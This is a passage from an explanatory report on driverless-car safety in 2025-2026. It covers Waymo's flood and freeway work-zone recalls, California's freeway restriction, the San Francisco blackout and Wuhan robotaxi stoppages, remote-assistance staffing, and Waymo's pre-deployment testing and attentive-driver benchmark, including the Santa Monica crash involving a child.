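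There is little evidence on whether cars entered floodwater again. In June, The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* described flooding as a problem that "a software patch failed to fix". If the patch was the April restrictions, at least one car must have driven into water afterward, but the phrase could also refer to an earlier change. *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis* (2026) reported that Waymo was periodically pausing service during severe weather that could cause flooding. Pausing service is a broader limit than avoiding certain roads, which suggests Waymo did not consider the April restrictions sufficient.

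Any such limit depends on a forecast. If a storm drops more rain than expected, or a water main bursts on a dry day, the cars will be on the road and will still tend to slow down and keep going.

### Thirteen entries into freeway work zones

The freeway problem developed over seven months. The spring dates in the table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The closed-lane entries for the fall come from Waymo's November filing, as described in Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026).

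| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 | One car enters a freeway work zone in Phoenix |
| April 19 | Five more cars do so in Phoenix |
| From April 20 | Waymo reviews the events and restricts freeway driving for a time |
| May 18 | Seven cars enter closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| May 19 | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| June 8 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
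| June 16 | Waymo begins installing new software |
| June 25 | Waymo's cars begin returning to freeways |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more entries into closed lanes |
| November 6 | Waymo updates the software again |
| November 9 | Three more entries |
| November 11 | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| November 17 | Waymo announces a nationwide freeway pause |
| November 19 | Waymo files two more recalls |

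In Phoenix, Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into work zones that road authorities had planned. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to make its cars more aware of closures. Because the measures were operational, they may have helped mainly with closures that Waymo knew about beforehand.

The seven cars in the Bay Area, some with passengers, drove between the cones that closed a lane. Elliot Slade told The Washington Times (2026) that his car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge". A rider quoted by The Next Web said there were police in the distance and the car sped up. Waymo offered that rider three free rides worth up to $40 each.

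Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days. A closure that misleads one Waymo car will probably mislead the next. In its report, NHTSA doesn't say whether the seven Bay Area cars entered the same closure. If they did, Waymo could have prevented most of those entries by blocking that stretch for the whole fleet as soon as the first car went in. The clustering also makes the total harder to interpret, since 13 entries on three dates may reflect only a few difficult layouts.

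### Two causes and the June update

Waymo gave two causes for the recall of 3,871 vehicles. The cars were "failing to recognize the construction zone" or giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The report attributes the Phoenix entries to failure to recognize the closures. For the Bay Area, it lists the two causes with "and/or", so it is unclear how many cars each one affected.

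A car can detect every cone and still fail to recognize a work zone, because it also has to work out that the cones together close a lane. The second cause, avoiding another hazard, can operate even after the software has recognized the closure. If the open lanes narrow and a truck moves toward the Waymo car, a planner that ranks the truck as the more serious hazard may steer between the cones because the closed lane has no traffic. Waymo hasn't said which hazards its cars were avoiding, but Slade's description of lanes merging fits this explanation.

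Briefly entering a closed lane may be the right choice if the alternative is a crash. Continuing at speed is much harder to justify, because workers or parked machinery may be a few hundred feet ahead. A good fix therefore has to cover what the car does after it enters the lane.

The June update was meant to address all of this. It improved the recognition of work zones, ranked them higher against other freeway hazards and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. It also improved the response to emergency vehicles in work zones. Separately, Waymo changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote assistants do more to help a car that had entered one.

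Better recognition alone would not have helped a car that recognized the closure but ranked it too low. The school bus defect was also a ranking error.

Waymo's cars began returning to freeways nine days after the company first installed the update, and the whole driverless fleet had it by June 29. Waymo had kept driverless cars off freeways since May 19, so the evidence that the update worked must have come mainly from simulation, test tracks and supervised driving. The recall report does not describe those tests.

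### Closed lanes again in the fall

The November filing lists eight times that Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, according to Rivers and Wilkins. On November 6, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes marked as closed with cones. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the 11 events.

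The June recall lists 13 entries in 38 days, and the November recall lists 11 in 40 days. These similar rates are a poor measure of whether the June update helped, because the recalled fleet had grown by about 16 percent, Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and nobody outside the company knows how many closures the cars encountered in either period. The November recall also covers Waymo's sixth-generation system, which the June recall left out because that system could not yet drive on freeways without a human, so some of the later entries may involve cars that the June recall did not cover.

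The 14 weeks between the return to freeways and October 1 are harder to explain. If no car entered a closed lane in that time, the update may have worked until a later release, a new vehicle or a different kind of closure exposed another weakness. Alternatively, there may have been entries over the summer that the filing doesn't count.

Sources give different dates for the best-known entry, in which three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates it to November 5, the day before the update. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on November 17, says it happened "last week", which would fit the three entries on November 9, three days after the update. Either way, the filing shows that three cars entered closed lanes after the update, so the update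 did not end the problem, unless those cars had yet to receive it.

According to Potter and Rivers, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass a police traffic break a day after the Burlingame entry. In a traffic break, one or more California Highway Patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to slow the traffic behind them, leaving an empty stretch ahead where crews can clear debris or a crash. The Waymo car drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it, and video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

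In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan doubts that this would have ended badly, since Waymo's cars are good at avoiding objects. But he points out that a car could get past the police and onto a road that workers believe is closed. People who think a road is empty may step into it without looking, and so lose much of the protection that their own caution provides.

### California's restriction and the November recalls

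The California DMV restricted Waymo's permits on November 11 and announced the decision six days later. The department found that Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering active work zones where people were present. It cited the Burlingame entry and the traffic break, and noted that both happened after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May events. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported that the order applies to both driverless testing and the taxi service.

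Waymo told Potter that the episodes were "largely isolated incidents" and that the one on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions. Such entries may well be rare per mile, but Waymo's filings list 24 of them in a seven-month period that included a five-week freeway pause, and the causes were similar enough for two recalls. The DMV's finding was reasonable even without an injury, because when a car drives at speed through a work zone and hits nobody, that is partly due to where the workers happened to be standing.

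Waymo then paused all its US freeway service, although the DMV has no authority outside California. The pause affected the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The taxis still run on surface streets, and Waymo continues to test on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

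On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. The first, 26E086, concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo's interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways, and it was still working on a permanent remedy at the end of November.

The second recall concerns intersections where a police officer or emergency worker directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Together, these accounts suggest the car stopped when told to, lost sight of the officer and then started driving as if the instruction had ended. Waymo finished installing a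 software fix on November 6, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

### Why cones and hand signals are difficult

A temporary closure makes a detailed map wrong. Waymo can add planned closures from published schedules, but crews may start early, finish late or move the cones during the night, and the schedules don't include closures caused by crashes.

A good map can mislead driving software, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a stretch of freeway lane is closed one time in a thousand, and the car sees a pattern of cones that is 500 times as likely when the lane is closed as when it is open. The probability of a closure rises from 0.1 percent to about 33 percent. Software that simply acts on the more likely possibility would stay in the lane despite strong evidence that it was closed.

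The car should weigh how bad each possible mistake would be. If entering a closed lane is 100 times as bad as needlessly avoiding an open one, the car should avoid the lane whenever the probability of a closure exceeds about 1 percent. The same reasoning applies to water of unknown depth. The threshold can't be zero, because braking or changing lanes on a freeway for every stray cone would also cause crashes. Choosing the threshold would still require a judgment about safety even if the car's perception became more accurate.

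Networks that learn from examples also have difficulty with work zones, which are a small part of ordinary driving and vary in their cones, barrels, signs, lighting and half-erased lane markings. A single cone on the shoulder usually means nothing, while a diagonal row of the same cones closes a lane. Drivers have to know this convention, because the row doesn't physically block the lane. Its gaps are wide enough for a car, as the Bay Area entries showed, so software that looks mainly for physically open space will find it there.

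A traffic break gives drivers even fewer cues, because no sign announces it and the only signal is the police car's movement. Normal freeway habits, such as passing a slow vehicle when the next lane is clear or moving away from a vehicle with flashing lights, suggest the wrong response. Hogan was confused by his first traffic break but slowed down and stayed behind, reasoning that an officer swerving across the road probably did not want to race. He argues that driving depends on this kind of social understanding as much as on rules.

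Hand signals also require the software to judge who has authority. It has to distinguish an officer from a bystander waving at a friend, decide which car the gesture is for, and let an officer's signal override a green light. It then has to retain the instruction until the officer changes it, even though the raised palm may last only two seconds and a bus may pass between the officer and the car. The Waymo car seems to have lost track of the instruction, much as Uber's and Cruise's software had lost track of pedestrians.

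Waiting for the officer to reappear would probably have avoided that collision. But always waiting is less safe than it sounds, because the officer may have left, and a car that waits indefinitely will block the intersection.

### Restricting the cars or repairing the software

A restriction works quickly and doesn't require understanding the fault. Waymo limited driving near possible floods on the day of the event, but began installing the June software 29 days after the Bay Area entries. A complete freeway ban is also certain to keep cars out of closed freeway lanes.

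Narrower restrictions are less dependable because someone has to predict where the hazard will be. The April measures for planned closures did not prevent the entries in May. Flood limits have the same weakness, as do restrictions that cover only one setting. The freeway pause, for example, does not cover work zones on surface streets or ordinary intersections where officers direct traffic, and a car could still misread a hand signal there.

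Restrictions also create risks. Without freeways, the taxis make longer trips on streets with more junctions, pedestrians and cyclists. Some passengers will also switch to human-driven cars, as they would have in Austin if Waymo had stopped driving during school hours. It is unclear how much harm this causes, and it would have to be weighed against the danger to road crews, who did not choose to share a closed lane with a driverless car.

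Only a repair can remove the fault everywhere, but its effect is easy to overestimate. A repair changes one release of the software, and a later release can weaken it. Engineers also usually test it on events they already know about. Waymo's November update either failed within days or had not reached every car. The school bus fix is also under investigation again.

Waymo was therefore right to restrict service first. It probably began lifting the May restriction too soon after the June update, though this is easier to see in hindsight. The safest approach would have been to resume service on a few freeways at hours when road crews rarely work, and to expand only after the cars had encountered enough real closures without entering any.

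Supervised testing can provide some of that evidence now. When a specialist takes over as the car approaches a line of cones, engineers can replay the recording to find out whether the software would have avoided the closed lane.

Before it lifts the restriction, the DMV wants proof that Waymo's driverless system can reliably detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other freeway hazards. Detection and response were separate problems in the flood. The most useful evidence would be how many closures the current software has encountered and how many it would have entered without a human at the wheel. The DMV has given no date for a decision.

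## Driverless fleets that stopped in traffic

Remote assistance works well when few cars need it at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco shut off traffic signals across much of the city, and Waymo's cars sent more requests than the company's remote assistants could promptly answer. Some cars waited in intersections and traffic lanes, and stopped Waymo cars delayed transit vehicles, an ambulance and fire crews. Three months later, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, China, apparently because of a shared fault.

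### How dark signals overloaded the assistants

The power cut followed a fire at a substation and affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car first asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go. This check is sensible because software that mistook a working red light for a dead one could drive into cross traffic. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

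Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission that some traffic signals were out by noon. At about 3 p.m., it began calling cars back because its own facilities were losing power. The cars' requests for confirmation rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., answers slowed, and some cars stayed at intersections until an assistant replied. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. It did not explain why the surge came so late. Heavier traffic may have contributed, as may nightfall, since the sun sets just before 5 p.m. at that time of year.

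Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and recorded 1,593 "stoppage events", an average of about two per car. The CPUC uses this term for stops of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help, and its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* sets out how much detail companies must report about them. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) described more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts stops, not cars.

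More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The count includes cars stuck in ordinary congestion, so some stops had nothing to do with dark signals. It also doesn't measure how long streets were blocked, since a two-minute stop and an hour-long stop each count once. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Most crossings went well, but a small share of failures was enough to cause trouble across the city.

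### What the stopped cars blocked

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 separate reports of driverless cars causing problems between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42 reports, Waymo cars blocked transit vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes.

Three incidents involved the fire department. Its crews reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. and had to move a Waymo car to make room for other units. This was well before the surge in requests, when Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way. At 5:32 p.m., firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocked the street and delayed one unit. A dispatcher who called Waymo for help was still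 on hold at 5:53 p.m.

The city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times that afternoon and evening, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. That day, 911 calls were about 40 percent above average. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo later told city supervisors that the surge in requests that kept cars waiting had also delayed hotline answers. The hotline delays made it harder to get the cars moved.

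Most of the city's 42 reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides. Suspending rides prevents new trips but doesn't move cars that have already stopped, and cars returning to a depot may still have to cross dark intersections. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and first responders had moved two, but the city has records of first responders moving cars in at least four incidents.

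SFMTA acknowledges that the effects of the stopped cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. Its staff were also too busy to record everything, so the figures are probably too low.

Six months earlier, during another city emergency on June 8, 2025, dispatchers called the Waymo hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor texted the company. This was a warning that the hotline could fail during an emergency, though it did not show how the cars would handle a blackout.

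Since the December blackout, Waymo has added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. The company can also mark a region as having a blackout, so cars there need fewer confirmations.

### The Wuhan stoppage

At 8:57 p.m. on March 31, 2026, Apollo Go taxis began stopping on major roads and elevated expressways in Wuhan. Some stood in fast lanes with their hazard lights flashing, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected, GDN Online reported. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) puts the city's fleet at over 1,000, so perhaps one car in ten stopped. The disruption lasted about two hours, according to CarExpert's *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage* (2026).

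The police blamed a "system malfunction", a term too broad to identify the cause. Apollo Go mentioned "network issues", according to CarExpert, while Caixin Global reported that a suspected system failure had triggered safety stops. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reported in late April that Baidu had yet to comment on the cause. A shared fault is still by far the most likely explanation, because a hundred cars are very unlikely to break down independently within two hours.

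One passenger's screen showed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, according to AP. Nobody came, so the passenger pressed the SOS button, heard that help was on the way, and eventually got out alone. Passengers could open the doors of the stopped cars, but some hesitated to step into heavy traffic. ForkLog (2026) relayed a journalist's report that some people were stuck for more than an hour and that one needed 30 minutes to reach customer service.

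The police reported no injuries, but CarExpert mentions at least three crashes linked to the stoppage. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes videos in which other vehicles had run into the backs of stopped taxis.

China stopped issuing new robotaxi permits in April and later resumed in some cities, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*.

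### Why cars in a fleet do not fail independently

Multiplying one car's failure rate by the number of cars gives the average number of failures in a fleet, but not how many will happen at the same time.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of 1,000 cars stops in traffic once every 1,000 hours. If the cars fail independently, about one stops each hour, and a single recovery crew might cope. The chance that 100 stop in the same hour is less than 1 in 10^150. Now suppose instead that a shared fault stops all 1,000 cars together once every 1,000 hours. The city then goes about six weeks without a stopped car before all 1,000 stop at once. The failure rate per car or per mile is the same for both fleets, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

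Cars in a fleet share software, maps, mobile networks, depots and remote assistants, so one problem can stop many of them at once. In Wuhan, something in the company's own systems seems to have failed. In San Francisco, the shared problem was a power cut, and the weak point was the limited number of people available to respond. Waymo says its cars there behaved as designed.

Waymo would have had to simulate the whole fleet and its staff during a large outage to find this problem. Testing one car at a dark signal would not have revealed it, because an assistant would normally have answered quickly.

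Suppose 1,000 cars each need one two-minute answer per hour from an assistant. That is 2,000 minutes of work per hour, which occupies about 33 assistants on average. If all 1,000 cars ask at once and no other requests arrive, 33 assistants need about an hour to answer them, and the average car waits about half an hour. If the ordinary requests continue, they take up all the assistants' time and the backlog never clears. Clearing it in an hour would then take about 67 assistants.

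Better software can make this worse. If the cars improve enough to need half as many answers on an ordinary day, the company might reduce its staff to 17. If every car still needs an answer during a blackout, those 17 people will take two hours to clear the same burst of requests.

Stopped cars can also create more work by blocking each other. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that this happened with some of the San Francisco robotaxis. Staff may have to move cars in a particular order to clear such a jam, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

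### What companies disclose about remote assistance

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote assistants. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, reports that all seven replied but none would disclose how often its cars need help. The table lists some of what they did disclose. The delay is the time data takes to travel one way between car and assistant, not counting the time a person needs to answer.

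| Company | Location of assistants | One-way delay (milliseconds) | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100 to 140, at worst 500 | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 from the car, 80 to it | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | As a last resort, up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 in the US, 250 abroad | No, but staff can prompt a stopped car onto a shoulder at 2 mph |
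| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 | No |

Markey's office treats the differences in delay as a serious risk. A tenth of a second would matter a great deal to someone steering a car remotely, but not to a car that waits several minutes for an answer. The office also criticizes Waymo for employing assistants abroad who have no US driver's license. That might affect the quality of their answers, although the wrong answer that sent a Waymo car past an Austin school bus came from an assistant in Michigan. Waymo told San Francisco's supervisors that the assistants' location had played no part in the December stoppage.

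The number of assistants is more relevant. Waymo told Markey that about 70 are on duty worldwide at any time, roughly half of them in the Philippines. Its fleet then had just over 3,000 cars, or about 43 per assistant. By November 2026, Waymo had 4,488 driverless cars and would have needed about 105 assistants on duty to keep the same ratio. Waymo argues that staffing need not grow as fast as the fleet, because its cars request help less often per mile as the software improves. This is reasonable for ordinary days, but a blackout can still cause many cars to request help at once.

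Waymo also told Markey that answers take "a matter of seconds" on average, and that its software resolves most requests before anyone responds. If each confirmation took 30 seconds, 70 people could answer one request from each of the 829 cars in about six minutes. Hotline calls went on much longer than that, so this estimate must leave something out. The cars may have sent another request at each intersection, or the answers may have taken longer. Waymo also assigns each request only to assistants certified for that type, so fewer than 70 may have been available. The average could still be a few seconds, since one bad evening hardly changes an average over many months.

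Zoox's reply describes a more useful safeguard. The company monitors how busy its assistants are and can call in more of them or reduce the number of available robotaxis. Reducing the number of robotaxis early would limit a backlog before cars start blocking streets.

Waymo has been slow to release figures about the blackout. *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company would not tell the state commission on January 9 how many cars had stalled. Waymo published the count of stops three weeks later. At a city hearing on March 2, it still declined to say how long the cars had blocked traffic, what its ratio of assistants to cars was, or when it would increase capacity, according to SFCTA.

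Waymo told Markey that detailed data on assistance would help its competitors. May Mobility objected that companies measure these rates differently, so comparing them could mislead. Both arguments have some merit as reasons to withhold assistance rates, but they are much weaker reasons to withhold the time and place of a stop on a public street, since any passerby can see the stop and the city needs the information for emergency planning.

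### When stopping is dangerous

A car that stops in the fast lane of an expressway forces every driver behind it to notice and avoid it. If the lane carries 1,200 vehicles an hour, 2,400 drivers have to do this during a two-hour stop. The passengers also have to choose between staying in a car that someone may hit and walking through traffic.

A stopped driverless car can endanger people far from it by delaying an ambulance or fire crew, as Cruise's cars had already done in 2023. When a driverless car is in the way, San Francisco's firefighters may first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's exterior speaker and microphone. If remote staff cannot move the car, the firefighters may have to do it themselves. A California law, AB 1777, required companies to have a hotline by July 1, 2026, that connects first responders to a person within 30 seconds. The hotline should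 end the long waits on hold, though someone will still have to move the car.

Cars therefore need a plan for when the assistants don't answer. Aurora (2026) told Markey that its trucks would then make a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo said its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with the assistants. In San Francisco, however, the connection seems to have worked, but the answers came late. A time limit on each request could cover that situation. After 30 seconds, for example, the car could turn right and park, or continue as at a four-way stop if its sensors showed that the way was clear.

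A car that moves without confirmation could guess wrong at a dark intersection and cause a serious crash. Waymo said its cars crossed the 7,000 dark signals without incident, and its caution may be part of the reason. Telling every car in a region that the power is out should reduce the number of requests for confirmation, but it also creates another shared input, which could mislead all the cars there at once if it is wrong.

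It also does not help with other causes. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in November 2026 several Waymo cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams, and the company paused service in the city again. Stopping was better than driving into deep water. But a storm, like a power cut, can stop many cars at once, so the company needs to reduce the number of cars on the road as soon as stops begin to rise, whatever the cause.

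## How a system is assessed before it drives without a human

Before a company runs cars with nobody at the wheel, it has to decide that the remaining risk is acceptable. Waymo's *Safe to deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show this. Waymo has described its own method in detail, but most public information about it comes from the company's employees.

### From a code change to the public road

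*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) says that Waymo tests its software in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads. If an engineer changes the software that predicts where pedestrians will walk, for example, one step is to replay recorded drives with the new version in control. These "simulated deployments" cover far more miles than test cars could drive in the same time. They can reveal regressions, which are situations that the previous version handled and the new one doesn't.

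Waymo also tests the software on a library of emergency scenarios. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022), it used more than 13,000 of them before it removed the human driver in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. In each scenario, another road user does something surprising, such as running a red light, and the software has to avoid the collision or make it less severe. Many scenarios started on a test track, where employees drove through safe versions of an encounter and dummies replaced pedestrians in the riskier ones. Engineers could then change the recorded positions or speeds to make a collision more likely. If a scene was too dangerous to stage, they built it entirely in the simulator.

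The library of test scenes has to suit the city where the system will drive. Waymo's cars met eight to nine times as many pedestrians in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix as in suburban Chandler, Arizona, and crowds of more than 20 people were 50 times as likely in San Francisco. Engineers therefore added scenes such as a pedestrian breaking away from a crowd or jumping from the back of a delivery truck.

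Before each driverless launch, Waymo repeats about 70 of the simulated scenarios on a closed course, using the same software and soft dummies that the car can safely hit. Waymo does this to check the simulator, since 70 encounters are too few to judge the car.

Trained specialists also supervise the software on public roads. When a specialist takes over, engineers simulate what the car would have done otherwise. Waymo reviewed 419 collisions from these simulations in which someone else had caused the conflict. The scenario library did not cover 106 of them, so engineers added new scenarios.

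Waymo then brings the evidence together in a readiness review. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) set out the review's twelve criteria in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, and the table describes six of them.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| Collision avoidance testing | Emergencies that other road users cause, compared with a modeled attentive driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
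| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowing and stranded cars, by duration and amount of driving |
| Rules of the road | Violations per mile, or successes per encounter |
| High severity | Scenarios likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Field safety | Problems that appear in service, including whether to suspend it |

The other six cover system hazards, cybersecurity, engineering requirements, pedestrians and cyclists, software bugs and the tracking of unresolved risks.

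Each method has an owner, who reports on the release. A steering committee of senior managers drafts a recommendation, and Waymo's Safety Board, which also decides on recalls, makes the final decision. The board approves the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower a target after a bad result. Waymo doesn't combine the twelve results into a single score, and failing one criterion doesn't automatically block a release, though single events have blocked or restricted deployments.

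The board can approve a release with limits. It can exclude some weather or roads, install the software gradually, cap the fleet's mileage and divide that mileage among cities. Waymo then checks whether the cars perform as predicted, a practice that *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) already described.

A gradual rollout catches common faults better than rare ones. Suppose a new fault occurs once in a million miles. A first stage capped at 100,000 miles has about a 10 percent chance of revealing it, while Waymo's full fleet would encounter it almost every day. The cap still limits the harm the fault can do before someone notices.

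The decision to remove the human follows the same review. Afterward, Waymo keeps running the scenario tests on new releases for its driverless cars (Waymo, 2022). A mistake that the tests miss is then more dangerous, because no specialist is on board to correct it.

### The modeled attentive driver

To pass the scenario tests, the software has to do at least as well as NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), Waymo's model of a human driver who is never drunk, sleepy or distracted. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) points out that no real person is so consistent.

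The model's response time depends on how quickly a surprise develops. Researchers mark the moment when a scene first departs from what a driver would expect and the moment when the danger should be clear. The gap between them is the ramp-up time. They then fit a straight line to data from real crashes and near-crashes in which the driver was watching the road:

response time = a + b × ramp-up time

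With invented values of 0.5 seconds for a and 0.8 for b, the modeled human would respond in 0.66 seconds to a child who appears within 0.2 seconds, and in 2.1 seconds to a car that takes 2 seconds to drift across. Waymo uses a lower value of a for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, so the modeled human responds faster in those conflicts.

Once the modeled driver responds, it brakes, and its deceleration increases at 30 m/s³ to a maximum of 8.3 m/s². The simulator also runs versions in which the driver swerves left or right while braking, and counts the best of the three results. This makes the benchmark stricter, because a real driver has to choose without knowing the outcome.

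Kusano and colleagues divided the San Francisco and Phoenix scenarios into 35 groups, such as vehicles cutting across the car's path. To pass, the software had to have no more collisions than the modeled driver in each group, and no more events with a substantial risk of serious injury. A collision with a pedestrian counted as such an event if the chance of serious injury was at least 10 percent for an adult or 1.5 percent for a child. The software met these criteria. Grouping prevents good results with cars from hiding bad results with pedestrians, but a success can still offset a failure within the same group.

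*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026), which Waymo first released in 2022, is the best-known comparison. It began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm that did not know the study's purpose reconstructed the crashes that had adequate records. The researchers then simulated the reconstructed crashes with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers.

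In 36 cases, the software had to respond to someone else's mistake and the collision was potentially avoidable. It avoided 20 of these collisions through ordinary driving, such as slowing early. The other 16 required emergency braking or steering.

| In the 16 emergencies | Waymo's software | Modeled driver |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

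The gap in collisions avoided is two crashes, both at intersections, and could easily be luck. The software and the modeled driver both avoided every collision in the seven emergencies involving pedestrians, cyclists or head-on conflicts. The evidence on severity is somewhat stronger, because the software had a lower injury risk in all six crashes that the modeled driver failed to avoid. All four authors worked for Waymo and used its simulator, so an outside replication would be valuable.

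A deeper limit is that the comparison measures only emergency reactions. Scanlon and colleagues gave the modeled attentive driver the same speed and position as Waymo's car until the emergency began. In one case, this made the modeled driver's crash slightly worse than the real one, because the original driver had been going a little slower than Waymo's software would have. The comparison cannot show whether a careful person would have avoided the emergency altogether, although ordinary caution had prevented more of the 36 crashes than emergency maneuvers did. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest a second model for caution.

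### The child struck in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting a child. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) used the company's model of an attentive driver to estimate that such a driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, and called the difference "a demonstration of the material safety benefit of the Waymo Driver".

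Waymo's post does not give the response times behind this comparison, but the published braking model allows an estimate. If both braked as the model assumes, the car took about 4 meters to slow to 6 mph, and the modeled human took about 2 meters to slow to 14 mph. The extra 2 meters mean the car started braking about a quarter of a second earlier. That is a plausible advantage for software, but the result is sensitive to small errors. If the modeled human had responded a tenth of a second sooner, the impact speed would have been about 12 mph.

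A human driver could also have avoided the collision by approaching slightly slower. If that driver needed one second to respond but was going 14 mph instead of 17, the same braking would have stopped the car just short of her. The modeled driver couldn't approach more slowly because its speed was set to the car's 17 mph.

Whether 17 mph was too fast depends on the information available to the car. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that the empty taxi had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. Five vehicles were queued at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The nine-year-old child got out of the fifth vehicle on the side away from the taxi and ran across the road between that vehicle and a large SUV ahead of it. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

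These facts partly support Waymo. The queue probably hid the child until she entered the road, and the taxi was driving below the speed limit when it hit her. Police also said she had crossed outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026).

The queue, the school and the time of day were evident even with the child out of sight. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman argues that a careful driver would have treated a child stepping out between cars as an ordinary event at school drop-off. He says models like Waymo's are useful but leave out caution before the danger appears. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he says that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, told Axios that Waymo should release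 its video.

Local opinion was divided. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* reported that Teamsters California, a union that sees robotaxis as a threat to its members' jobs, wanted the state to suspend Waymo's permit. A parent from a street-safety group saw benefits in cars that obey stop signs and react quickly.

Waymo is probably right about reactions, but its claim does not address the criticism about speed. NHTSA planned to examine how the software is meant to behave around schools, including whether it keeps to posted limits. The NTSB's preliminary report does not give the taxi's speed inside the 15 mph zone. A car doing 17 mph so soon after leaving the zone may have sped up legally at the boundary, or it may already have been over the limit inside the zone.

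### Safety cases and standards

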